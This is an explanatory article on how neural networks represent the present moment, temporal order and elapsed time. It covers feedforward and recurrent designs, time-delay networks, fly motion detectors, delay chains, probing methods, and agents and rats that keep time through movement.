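# How neural networks represent the present moment, temporal order and elapsed time

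## What does it mean for a neural network to represent time explicitly?

An artificial neural network is a system of simple computing units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that turns an input such as a sound or a sentence into an output such as a label or a prediction. Its activity unfolds in time, as any physical process does. Whether the network also represents time, in the sense of carrying information about when things happen, is a separate question, which engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have answered in different terms. The question also arises for brains, where it is related to an old puzzle about how people experience the present. The specious present is the brief interval that people seem to experience as present, as when all the notes in a bar of a song seem to be happening now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) traces the term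 to E. R. Clay and its wide use to William James, who took it up in 1890.

### A beep, a boop and a network

Suppose a microphone feeds a network, and a short beep sounds, followed 300 milliseconds later by a boop. The network runs in steps of 100 milliseconds, and each of its units holds a number called its activity. One input unit goes to 1 during the beep and another goes to 1 during the boop, so the input is (1, 0) at the beep, (0, 0) in the silence and (0, 1) at the boop. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies the activity passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted activities it receives and applies a simple function to the sum to get its own activity. Designers usually arrange units in layers. The input units feed one or more layers of hidden units, which have no direct contact with the outside world, and these feed the output units. Training gradually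 adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

In a feedforward network, signals run from input to output with no loops, so when the boop arrives, the input (0, 1) produces the same output whether a beep sounded 300 milliseconds earlier, an hour earlier or never. Chappelier, Gori and Grumbach (2001), in *Time in Connectionist Models*, write this as o(t) = F(i(t)), meaning that the output at time t depends only on the input at time t. An engineer can get around this limit by storing recent inputs and presenting them side by side in an input window. With a window four steps long, the beep is still in the first slot when the boop fills the last one.

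A recurrent network has loops. The activity of its hidden units at one step feeds into their activity at the next, which in the simplest case gives

h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t−1)),

where x is the input, W holds the weights from the input, U holds the weights of the loop, and h is the hidden state, the internal activity that the network carries from step to step. The boop now meets a hidden state that the beep has already altered, so the same sound can have a different effect.

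However, a network with a loop does not necessarily deal with time in the world. Some networks take many internal steps to reach an answer about a single still image. Chappelier and colleagues call this internal time and distinguish it from external time, which is the time in the problem itself.

### Now, before and how long ago

A network that receives the two sounds might carry information about which moment is now, which sound came first, or how long ago the beep happened. Psychologists divide the subject more finely. Block and Zakay, in a list that the philosopher Ian Phillips quotes in *Experience and Time*, separate simultaneity, successiveness, temporal order, duration and temporal perspective. For networks, the three-way division is already quite useful, because a system can have one of these three kinds of information without the others.

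If the beep switches on a hidden unit and a loop keeps it on, the unit's activity when the boop arrives shows that a beep came first. That activity is the same after 300 milliseconds as after an hour, so the network represents order but not elapsed time. A unit that resets to zero at any sound and then climbs by a fixed amount at each step gives the time since the last sound, but not which sound it was or what came before it. A network with a separate counter for each sound (beep 500 milliseconds ago, boop 200 milliseconds ago) would have enough information to work out the order, though a later stage would still have to compare the two numbers.

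Unlike order and elapsed time, the present moment cannot be worked out from dates alone. Dennett and Kinsbourne, a philosopher and a neurologist writing in 1992, imagine a message that a missile was launched at 6:04:23.678. The message will always be accurate, but it may be useless by 6:05, and someone who has it but no clock cannot tell whether the launch is happening now or happened last year. A feedforward network without a window over past inputs is in roughly the opposite situation. It responds to a sound while the sound is playing, or very soon after, so a device wired to its output can act at the right moment, but no state in the network marks that moment as present in contrast with any other.

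### The time of a representation and the time it represents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) adds the referent, the thing the vehicle is about. In the running example, a pattern of hidden activity is the vehicle, that a beep occurred is the content, and the sound itself is the referent. A vehicle starts, lasts for a while and stops. Its content can also concern starting, lasting and stopping, but the vehicle's timing need not match the timing it represents. For example, the word "boop" comes first in the phrase "a boop after a beep", although the phrase describes a boop that comes second.

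Dennett and Kinsbourne think a brain can represent A as coming before B without first representing A and then representing B. They illustrate this with the slow mails of the British Empire. Britain signs a peace treaty in Belgium on day 1, but its soldiers still fight a battle at New Orleans on day 15. If news of the battle reaches the commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty, by a slower route, on day 40, he can still tell that the treaty came first because the letters are dated. Dennett and Kinsbourne admit that brains have no calendar from which to date their signals, but they think the same principle applies.

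The philosopher D. H. Mellor had held the opposite, that "perceptions of temporal order need temporally ordered perceptions". On his account, we see one event precede another when we see it first and that perception affects our perception of the second. Dennett and Kinsbourne concede part of this. A spot moving right across a cinema screen may differ from one moving left only in the order of the frames, so the visual system has to preserve the timing of its signals until some circuit has detected the direction. After that, the content "left to right" can travel through the brain at any speed, as long as it arrives in time to guide behaviour.

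In support, they cite Efron, who showed in 1973 that people can easily tell apart pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that differ only in the order of their two parts, even when the gap between the parts is a fraction of what people need to say which came first. At such short gaps, a listener would hear beep-boop and boop-beep as different noises but be unable to say which began with the beep. The result shows that order can affect processing without being available as order, a distinction that matters for everything below about networks. It does not refute Mellor outright, since the early signals did arrive in order.

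It also explains why a network can represent one event after another without representing their order. A feedforward network without a window goes into one state for the beep and then another for the boop. An observer can note the sequence, but the second state would have been the same whatever came before it, so it carries no information about the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about experience, using an example from the philosopher Barry Dainton. Five people stand in line facing a tennis match with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for a moment. Each person gets a glimpse of the match, but nobody sees the ball move.

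A sequence can itself represent order, as it does in speech, but only if some further process responds differently to beep-boop than to boop-beep. Izchak Miller formulated a stronger principle for experience, that awareness of two successive tones must involve awareness of both at once. Philosophers dispute that principle, but the distinction between the two kinds of succession does not depend on it.

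### The senses of "explicit"

The best-known use of "explicit" in this area comes from Elman (1990), who in *Finding Structure in Time* called time explicit when it appears as an extra dimension of the input. The first event takes the first position in a list of numbers, the second event takes the second position, and so on. This list is an input window, and it puts a rigid limit on how long a pattern can last. Partly for that reason, Elman preferred to give the network a memory and represent time implicitly, "by the effect it has on processing".

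Elman's sense of "explicit" depends on how time enters a network and has little to do with what happens to it there. Suppose that all the slots of a window feed a hidden layer through equal weights. Beep-boop and boop-beep then produce identical sums, so the order, which was explicit at the input, is lost in the hidden layer. A recurrent network, on the other hand, might have a hidden unit that is active only after a beep and a boop in that order. The output units could use that unit's activity directly, but time would still be implicit under Elman's classification. Chappelier and colleagues use the terms differently. They call the window an "external" representation of time, say that recurrent networks represent time implicitly, and use "explicit" for designs that build time into the parts, for example as transmission delays on the connections.

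In a second sense, information is explicit when a system can access it easily. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented*, proposed that explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved" (quoted in Steiner). The numeral 5 gives the number five immediately, whereas "the fifth root of 3125" refers to the same number but requires a calculation. Explicitness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on what the reader of the information can compute.

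A natural test of whether a network represents time explicitly is whether a weighted sum of its activities gives the elapsed time, since a single further unit could compute that sum. A unit whose activity rises by 0.1 at every step after the beep passes, because multiplying its activity by ten gives the number of steps. Another network might instead have two units that count in cycles from the beep, one repeating 0, 1, 2 and the other repeating 0 to 4. Together they determine the number of steps exactly, up to 14, but to recover it a later stage must multiply the first activity by 10 and the second by 6, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 15. This second network contains the elapsed time, but not in a form that a simple readout can use.

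Steiner thinks that ease of access is the wrong criterion for explicit representation. It counts knowledge as explicit even if it is only stored in the connection weights, as long as the system could use it, and it excludes information that one specialised process uses but no other can access. For a system to represent something explicitly at a given time, his definition requires a distinct structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying the content. The structure may be spread over many units and share units with other structures, but it must not coincide completely with the structure that carries some other content.

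If a network is trained on beeps that are always followed by a boop 300 milliseconds later, the interval will shape its weights. The network may then predict the boop on time without any activity that stands for 300 milliseconds. In Daniel Dennett's terms, the interval is represented tacitly. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes Dennett's scheme, in which an explicit representation is a physical item in the system that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is whatever the explicit ones logically imply: a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is built into the system, as the rules of arithmetic are built into the circuits of a pocket calculator that never looks them up. When the order of two events follows from their separate elapsed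 times, that order is implicit in Dennett's sense, which differs from Elman's.

In the most demanding sense, a network represents time explicitly when one of its states has temporal content, such as "beep first" or "300 milliseconds ago". It is not enough for the state to vary reliably with time. The echo of a handclap fades in a regular way, but we would not say that the room represents how long ago the clap was. Spitzer adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's condition that a state represents something only if its function is to carry that information. On this view, a state can acquire a function through natural selection, learning or design. Training could give a network's state this function if it shaped the state because the state helped the network time its response. Unlike an echo, such a state can also be wrong. If the beep occurred 500 milliseconds ago, a state with the content "300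 milliseconds ago" is in error.

For comparing networks with brains, the most useful definition of an explicit representation of time is a state that stands for a time, an order or a duration and that later stages can read out directly. Time is implicit when it only affects processing and no state stands for it.

### Decodable information and used information

Researchers usually look for such states with a decoder, or probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a separate model that learns to predict some property from a network's activity. If the probe can predict from the hidden state how long ago the beep was, the hidden state carries that information. But the same review warns that activity can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

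A network can carry information about elapsed time without using it. Suppose a network whose task is to name the current sound has some hidden units that register that sound and another that jumps to 1 at a beep, then loses a tenth of its activity at every step. An experimenter can decode the time since the beep perfectly from the fading unit. But that unit's connection to the output has a weight of zero, so deleting the unit leaves the network's answers unchanged.

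The experiment can also mislead. If every boop comes exactly 300 milliseconds after a beep, a decoder that seems to read "300 milliseconds" may only be detecting boops, and the experimenter has to vary the gap to find out. A powerful decoder may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, as it would with the two circular counters. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They gave each word type a random label and measured how much better a probe did on the real linguistic property than on the random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn.

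*Use and usability* (2026) states that information can be decodable from a system and still have no causal role in it. This problem also arises in the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which the category of a seen object could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Similarly, in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), the hidden units of a recurrent network rose and fell like a counter, which is suggestive, but this activity may have no causal role in the agent's timing.

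To show that a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to intervene on it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a linguistic property from a language model's internal activity and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed randomly chosen directions of activity. How well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task. In a similar test for time, an experimenter would take a network that predicts the boop and alter its hidden state so that the decoder outputs 200 milliseconds since the beep instead of 100. The experimenter would then check whether the network predicts the boop 100 milliseconds sooner.

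A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects, replacing parts of their internal activity with activity from other runs. In the middle layers, replacing the parts that corresponded to the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the corresponding parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

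## Can a feedforward network represent order and predict when something will happen?

A feedforward network that receives one frame at a time can predict when something will happen if it makes the prediction while the cue is in the frame. Suppose a light flashes at frame 0 and a reward arrives at frame 5. If one input unit registers the light and another registers the reward, the network receives (1, 0), then (0, 0) four times, then (0, 1). Training can set the weights so that the light produces an output of 5, meaning "reward in five frames". A single connection of weight 5 from the light's input unit to the output unit would be enough.

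That output explicitly represents a delay. A later stage can read it directly, and the output would be wrong if the reward came at frame 7. But the network has not timed anything. The delay was implicit in the weight until the light appeared, and the output that made it explicit disappears one frame later.

### Why it cannot count down

The correct answers on blank frames 1 to 4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The network's output is a fixed function of the current frame, o(t) = F(i(t)), and the four frames are identical, so the output is the same on all of them. At least three of the four outputs must therefore be wrong. If training minimises the squared error on these frames, the network settles on the average of the correct answers, 2.5, which is wrong on every frame.

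Adding layers or units does not help. Chappelier and colleagues cite a theorem that a feedforward network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function of its input over a bounded range. But the number of frames until the reward is not a function of the current frame, because the same frame has four different correct answers.

The same argument applies to a task that Elman gave to a recurrent network. The network read a stream of the invented syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order, one letter at a time, and had to predict the next letter. It could not predict which consonant would come next, but it did predict when one was due. A network that received only the current letter could not predict when the u's in "guuu" would end. Another "u" follows each of the first two and a consonant follows the third, so the best it could do is give a consonant a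 probability of one third at every "u".

The argument assumes that the weights stay fixed, that no activity is left over from earlier frames, and that the frames are identical. If the light were a burning candle, a network could learn to read the elapsed time from the candle's height in a single image. De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, found that real videos often provide fewer such cues than one might expect. They tested methods that estimate what percentage of an activity a video has already shown. On the usual datasets of real videos, these methods did no better than counting frames, but they did use the images in artificial videos that showed progress directly. An agent can also keep time by moving so that successive frames differ, as the next section describes.

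Alternatively, the network's output could start a kitchen timer at 5. The combined system would count down correctly, but the timer would do the counting.

### What an input window adds

An input window gives the network recent frames along with the current one, so that o(t) = F(i(t), …, i(t−k)). Take a window of five frames, and let c₀ be 1 if the light is on now, c₁ be 1 if it was on one frame ago, and so on up to c₄. One output unit can then compute

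y = 5c₀ + 4c₁ + 3c₂ + 2c₃ + c₄.

As the light moves back through the window, it meets a smaller weight at each step, and the output counts down.

| Frame | Current input | Frames until reward | Output from the current frame alone | Output from a five-frame window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | light | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | blank | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | blank | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | blank | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

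With weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the same unit would output the time since the light. Order is nearly as easy to compute. If a beep and a boop have each sounded once within the window, a unit can subtract the time since the boop from the time since the beep. A positive result means the beep came first.

A window of n frames reaches back only n−1 steps, so the network can't distinguish a light that flashed before then from one that never flashed. If the reward came ten frames after the light, a network with a five-frame window would receive five blank frames at every step from frame 5 to frame 9, and would therefore give the same output at each of those steps.

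Elman had other objections to windows. They require a store that collects the inputs and holds them until the network can process them together, and he doubted that biological systems have one. Something also has to determine when the network should process the store's contents. A fixed window is also awkward for speech, because words and sentences vary so much in length.

He thought the most serious problem was that a window does not easily separate a pattern's shape from its position. Compare these two inputs:

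0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0

A person would see the same pattern twice, the second time two steps later. But the two lists differ in four of their nine places, and the distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 2. The distance from the upper list to a list of nine zeros is √3, or about 1.73. By this measure, a three-step sound is closer to silence than to the same sound two steps later. Training can teach a network to give both lists the same output, but Elman pointed out that this learning would not carry over to new patterns, which the network would have to learn separately at each position.

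### Sharing weights across time

Speech researchers had already published a good solution to the problem of shifted patterns. A designer can build one small detector and apply it at every position in the window, instead of giving each position its own weights. In Elman's example, suppose the detector covers three steps and becomes active only if all three contain a 1. It becomes active once on each list, at the second position on the upper list and at the fourth on the lower one. A unit that adds up the detector's activity over all positions therefore gets 1 both times, and it would do the same for a shift that never occurred in training. Applying the same detector at every position is a form of convolution, which convolutional networks for images perform across space.

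Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, used a time-delay network to tell apart the consonants b, d and g in Japanese speech. The input was 150 milliseconds of sound, cut into 15 frames with 16 frequency measurements each. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer covered three frames at a time and used the same 48 weights at each of 13 positions. Each of the three units in the second hidden layer covered five successive positions of the first layer, which together spanned seven frames of sound. Each output unit added up the activity of one of these three units over time. During training, the researchers calculated the weight changes separately for each position and applied their average to every position.

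The network identified 98.5% of the consonants in 1,946 test samples from three speakers. Hidden Markov models were a standard statistical method for speech at the time, and the best one the researchers tried identified 93.7%. The network also gave the right answer for a sample of "do" when the researchers moved it 30 milliseconds earlier or later in the window.

The network was still partly limited by its window. When Waibel and colleagues shifted all the training samples by 20 milliseconds, the error rate rose by 2.6 percent, which they attributed to effects at the edges of the window. Stacking layers lets later units cover a longer stretch of input, but that stretch is still finite. A detector with a fixed span also has no built-in way to treat a slower version of a sound as the same pattern.

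The network only partly solved the problem of when to examine the window. One hidden unit learned to mark the start of the vowel by switching off there, and later layers used this to base their decision on features at the right moment. But the researchers had centred every sample on a hand-labelled vowel onset, so a person had already chosen roughly where to look. A network that runs continuously would avoid this by producing an output at every frame, though some later process would still have to decide which outputs to act on.

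Shared weights also make timing harder, because summing a detector's activity over all positions discards when the pattern occurred. This works well for identifying a consonant, but a network that has to predict when something will happen after the consonant must keep the positions separate until it has computed how long ago the consonant occurred.

### Delays inside the circuit

A window can be built into a network's connections instead of a separate store in front of the network. Waibel and colleagues describe their units in two equivalent ways, either as covering three stored frames or as receiving each input directly and again through connections that delay it by one and two frames. In the second description, nothing has to collect the frames beforehand.

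Animals use delays of this kind to detect motion. A single light-sensitive cell in a fly's eye responds the same way whether a bar passes to the left or to the right, so the fly's nervous system has to compare neighbouring cells over time to work out the direction. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) reviews a model that Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed after studying how a beetle turned as it walked on a spherical maze. The model needs two inputs from different places, a delay on one of them, and a nonlinear way of combining them.

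Suppose a spot of light passes a left-hand sensor at step 0 and a right-hand sensor at step 1. The detector delays the left signal by one step and multiplies it by the right signal. Both arrive at step 1, so the product is 1. If the spot moves the other way, the right signal arrives at step 0 and the delayed left signal at step 2, so the product is 0 at every step. A mirror-image unit delays the right signal instead, and subtracting its output gives +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. If the detector added the two signals instead of multiplying them, its total output over the whole passage would be 2 in either direction.

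The detector has no loops, yet its output depends on what happened a step earlier. An output of +1 means "left before right", and a later stage can read it directly, so the detector represents order explicitly. It works only for a narrow range of intervals. With an exact one-step delay, a spot that took three steps to cross would produce no response. Real delays are less exact, because they come from cells that respond slowly and stay active for a while. The output disappears once the spot has passed, so it does not show how long ago the motion happened.

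T4 and T5 cells are the first cells in the fruit fly's motion pathway to respond selectively to direction. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions. When researchers blocked both types, the large motion-sensitive neurons further along the pathway lost their response to motion, and walking flies stopped turning with a moving scene. The fly therefore uses information from these cells to guide its turning.

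The cells do not follow Hassenstein and Reichardt's model exactly. Barlow and Levick had proposed that in the rabbit retina, a delayed signal from one side cancels a cell's response to motion opposite to its preferred direction. Haag and colleagues measured calcium signals in T4 and T5 cells and found that responses to motion in the preferred direction were amplified and responses to motion in the opposite direction were suppressed. Electrical recordings from T4 cells did not show the amplification, so its mechanism is still in dispute.

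The real circuit is not a pure feedforward network, since T4 cells also receive input from other T4 cells of the same subtype. But delays seem to account for most of the difference in how a T4 cell responds to opposite directions of motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes simulated networks based on the fly's wiring, in which this difference came mainly from the timing of inhibition from one type of input cell.

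### Chains that pass activity along

A motion detector holds a signal only briefly, but a longer chain of units can hold it for longer as each unit passes its activity to the next. In *Memory without feedback in a neural network*, Goldman (2009) showed that such a chain can maintain a short-term memory. Earlier work had suggested that activity could outlast its stimulus only if positive feedback kept it going.

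His earlier *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* (2007) describes how the chain works. Each stage responds gradually to the stage before it, with a time constant τ, which is the time its activity would take to fall to about 37% of its starting value if it received no input. If a brief pulse sets the first stage to 1 at time 0 and the connections neither strengthen nor weaken the signal, the activity of stage n is

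aₙ(t) = (t/τ)ⁿ⁻¹ e^(−t/τ) / (n−1)!

Activity in the nth stage peaks at (n−1)τ. If τ is 100 milliseconds, the second stage peaks at 100 milliseconds and the fourth at 300. The pulse spreads out as it moves along the chain.

A weighted sum of the stages' activity then gives the elapsed time. The first stage has a weight of 0, the second 1, the third 2 and so on. In a very long chain, the sum is exactly t/τ. In a chain of ten stages, it is 2.99 at 300 milliseconds, very close to the correct value of 3. At 1,000 milliseconds it is only 3.33 instead of 10, because much of the activity has left the end of the chain. A sum with equal weights gives a steady signal that the pulse occurred, which also lasts roughly N × τ in a chain of N stages.

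Chains like this may be hard to recognise in a brain. Goldman notes that individual neurons will generally show mixtures of these peaks, although the network as a whole still works as a delay line. He also found that recurrent networks can work this way, with activity passing through a sequence of states despite loops in the wiring. One biological candidate is the synfire chain, which Abeles proposed in 1982 as a model of the cortex. Chappelier and colleagues describe it as small groups of neurons that pass a wave of activity from one group to the next. In their account, a neuron can belong to several chains, but interference between chains limits how many a network can store.

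Noise limits how long a trace can last. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) measured how much of the signal in past inputs remains in a network's present state, relative to the noise, and summed this over all past moments to get a total memory capacity. For linear networks whose patterns of activity evolve independently, the capacity is exactly 1, however many neurons there are. No network of N neurons can exceed N. To reach that limit, a network must have a feedforward chain, possibly hidden within recurrent wiring, that amplifies the signal. Amplification helps because noise enters at every stage, and noise that enters late is amplified less than the signal. Real neurons cannot amplify indefinitely because their activity saturates, which lowers the maximum to √N, or 100 for a network of 10,000 neurons.

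A feedforward network has memory if its connections have delays or its units respond slowly. Its output then depends on a stretch of the past, even though no signal returns to an earlier unit. The distinction between feedforward and recurrent networks is less sharp than the names suggest, because discrete-time simulations usually represent a slow unit as a unit with a connection to itself.

### How a network can output a time

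In the opening example, the reward always came after five frames, so a single number was enough to predict when it would come. Suppose instead that the reward comes at frame 2 after the light in 40% of trials and at frame 6 in the other 60%.

*Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, calls regression the simplest approach, which outputs one number for the time of the event. A network trained to minimise squared error would output the average, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 frames, although the reward never comes at frame 4 or 5.

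A network can avoid this by giving a probability for each future time bin. With six output units, one for each of the next six frames, the correct output at the light is (0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0.6). If time is continuous, the output is a curve over future time. In *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past* (2021), a cue that always precedes an event by the same interval produces a curve with a sharp peak at that interval. When a single answer is needed, *Intensity-free Integral-based Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2023) takes the earliest time by which the total probability reaches 0.5. In the example this is frame 6, because the total is only 0.4 through frame 5.

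A hazard rate is the probability that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For frame k it is

h(k) = p(k) / (1 − p(1) − … − p(k−1)),

where p(k) is the probability that the event happens at frame k. The hazard is 0.4 at frame 2 and 0 at frames 3, 4 and 5. At frame 6 it is 0.6/0.6 = 1, because a reward that has not come by then is certain to come. In continuous time the hazard is a rate. If it is 2 per second, the probability that the event happens in the next 10 milliseconds is about 0.02.

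A network without memory can produce any of these outputs when the light appears, including the whole hazard curve, but it cannot update them. If frame 2 passes without a reward, the correct prediction at frame 3 is that the reward will certainly come in three frames. To make that prediction, the network needs some trace of the light, which a window or a chain, for example, can provide.

Predicting some events does not require tracking elapsed time. Suppose a reward arrives with probability 0.1 at every frame, regardless of what happened before. The hazard is then always 0.1 and the expected wait is always ten frames, so a network that gives the same output on every blank frame can be right on all of them.

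## How can a network with no memory still measure duration?

A feedforward network that receives one frame at a time gives the same output whenever it receives the same frame, so it can keep time only if something outside it changes as time passes. In one 2019 experiment, an agent controlled by a feedforward network moved its gaze so that successive frames differed. In another that year, researchers connected counters to a feedforward image classifier and used the counts to estimate how long videos lasted.

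### Keeping time by moving the gaze

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Ben Deverett and colleagues at DeepMind adapted a task that neuroscientists use with people and monkeys. The agent viewed a simulated screen and acted by making small eye movements. Once it was looking at a cross in the centre, a target appeared, followed by a red flash and then, after an interval, a yellow flash. The agent then had to wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to the target. The interval varied at random among ten values from 10 to 100 frames (167 to 1,667 milliseconds). The agent earned a reward if its wait was close enough to the interval, and training made rewarded actions more likely.

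The researchers compared two kinds of agent that differed in one 128-unit component. The recurrent agent used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps. The other agent used a feedforward layer, so each eye movement depended only on the current frame.

The recurrent agent reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including new ones outside the range it had trained on. Its counter-like activity peaked at the yellow flash, then took the same amount of time to return to its starting level. An agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights learned the task just as well.

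The feedforward agent also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately than the recurrent agent, and it generalised less well to new intervals. Recordings of its gaze suggest how it measured the interval. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre during the first interval, but the feedforward agent moved its gaze along a fixed path across the screen, starting at the red flash. At the yellow flash, its gaze switched to another fixed path that led to the target. After a longer interval, its gaze had moved further along the first path before switching, and it took longer to reach the target.

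A made-up version on a grid shows why this works. At the red flash, the gaze starts moving right along the top row, one column per frame. If the yellow flash comes 30 frames later, the gaze is at column 30. The yellow flash sends it down to the bottom row, where it moves left one column per frame and reaches a target at column 0 about 30 frames later. The network needs no memory because each frame shows where the gaze is, and that position determines the next move. The two rows are necessary because if the gaze returned along the top row, the frame at column 20 would be the same in both directions, and the network would have to make the same move both times.

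Deverett and colleagues call the strategy "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination in which individuals pass information to each other through their environment, and here the agent passes information to itself.

In the grid version, the gaze position explicitly represents elapsed time during the first interval. The column number is the number of frames since the red flash, and the network can read it from the image. Training would favour this gaze path because it helps the agent respond on time. On the way back, the column gives the time remaining, but the original duration is lost. An agent looking at column 10 of the bottom row could be finishing an interval of 20 frames or one of 90.

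The state that carries the time from one frame to the next is outside the network. The real agent's hidden units differed with elapsed time, but only because the current frame did. If the screen went blank, the network would have no input that varied with elapsed time. By contrast, *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent agent that kept time even on a blank video. The gaze recordings are only correlational, so a stronger test would push the gaze further along its path during the first interval and check whether the agent waited longer.

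The feedforward agent's errors resembled human ones. In people and other animals, the spread of responses grows roughly in proportion to the interval. The agent's spread grew a little more slowly. Doubling the interval multiplied the part that varied with duration by about 1.6. Like people, the agent also waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest ones. In a standard model of this bias, people measure an interval imprecisely and then adjust their estimate towards the intervals they expect. The model fitted the agent's data approximately, but that is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since the agent seems to have been timing with its gaze. Deverett and colleagues also note that the correct version of such a model is hard to identify from behaviour alone.

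### Rats that use a treadmill as a clock

Deverett and colleagues compared their agent to the rats in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015). The rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart (Harvard, *Creatures of habit*, 2015), and learned to fill the gap with a stereotyped sequence of movements. Damage to the motor cortex before training prevented rats from learning the sequence, but damage after training had no noticeable effect on it. These results do not settle whether the movements kept time or a clock elsewhere in the brain controlled them.

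Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior* by interfering with the external clock. Rats had to wait seven seconds before approaching a reward at the front of a 90-centimetre treadmill, whose belt moved backwards at 10 centimetres per second. Most of the 54 rats learned to start at the front, let the belt carry them to the rear wall, and then run forward. The ride took about as long as the required wait, so a rat could arrive on time without estimating anything. Fourteen rats did not adopt this routine, and their timing was worse.

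The researchers then varied the belt's speed at random between 5 and 30 centimetres per second, so that the ride no longer took a fixed time. Ten new rats trained this way never became as accurate as the original group, and 14 rats that had already mastered the routine became less accurate when the speed began to vary. The rats' timing therefore depended on the treadmill, but nobody has shown that the agent's timing depends on its gaze in the same way.

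According to The Transmitter's *David Robbe challenges conventional notions of time and memory*, Robbe, one of the study's authors, thinks that we have no clocks in our brains and perceive time through our interactions with the world. The treadmill results don't establish such a broad claim. They show that rats rely on an external clock when a convenient one is available and do worse without it, which we would also expect if their internal clock were imprecise. A varying belt speed also makes the running itself less predictable.

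### When the world is a poor clock

A memoryless agent can use its surroundings as a clock only if those surroundings can hold the information the task requires. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simple cooking game on a small grid. In one task, the agent put an onion in an oven that ran for either a short or a long time, then had to carry the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. The memoryless agent always delivered the soup, but only 8.3% of its training runs passed the timing test. For recurrent agents with at least 125 memory units, between 75% and 100% of the runs that learned to deliver soup passed.

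Pednekar and colleagues attribute the earlier success of DeepMind's feedforward agent to temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an agent's predictions of reward from one step to the next, and conclude that this method was not enough for their task. The training method does matter. When Deverett and colleagues calculated the learning updates over 10 frames instead of 100, the feedforward agent did much worse, probably because the training could no longer connect an early eye movement with a reward many frames later. But the training method cannot provide a trained agent with information about how much time has passed in the current trial.

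A more likely explanation is that the agent can't easily use the kitchen to store a duration. It has to stand next to the oven to collect the soup, and if it stands on the same square after a short wait as after a long one, its input is the same and it has to choose the same counter. Another task supports this explanation. The memoryless agent could sometimes take the soup out at the right moment, which requires only a walk of the right length that ends at the oven.

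### Counting changes in a video

In *Activity in perceptual classification networks* (2019), Roseboom, Fountas and colleagues proposed that people judge duration by tracking how much their perception changes, without a pacemaker, an internal process that ticks at a regular rate. They filmed walks through a city and around a leafy campus, and quiet scenes in offices and cafés, then cut the footage into silent videos lasting 1 to 64 seconds. Fifty-five people watched the videos and estimated their durations without counting.

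The researchers then fed the same videos, at 30 frames per second, to AlexNet, a feedforward network already trained to sort still images into 1,000 categories. For each of four layers, they measured the distance between the layer's activity for one frame and for the next. If the distance exceeded a threshold, that layer's counter went up by one. The threshold then jumped to its maximum and gradually decayed until the next counted change.

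In one of the upper layers, for example, the threshold started at 35 and decayed towards 5 with a time constant of 100 frames. If we ignore the added random noise, a change of size 20 would not count immediately after another counted change, but would count about 2.3 seconds later.

A regression then converted the four counts into a single estimate in seconds. The researchers fitted it to the videos' true durations, not people's estimates, so any human-like errors had to come from somewhere else.

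The system overestimated short videos and underestimated long ones, as people did. This is not very strong evidence, because a regression that predicts from imperfect information tends to give estimates that are too close to the average. The differences between scenes are more informative. People judged city scenes about 6% longer than average and office and café scenes about 4% shorter. The system's estimates were about 24% longer for city scenes and less than 10% shorter for office and café scenes. It exaggerated the effect of city scenes but put the scenes in the same order as people did, and the counts showed the same pattern before the regression.

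The classifier was necessary for this result. When Roseboom and colleagues measured changes in the raw pixels instead, the estimates were much worse and did not show the human biases. The estimates also became more like people's when the classifier received only the part of each frame that a viewer was looking at, but not when the gaze recording came from a different video.

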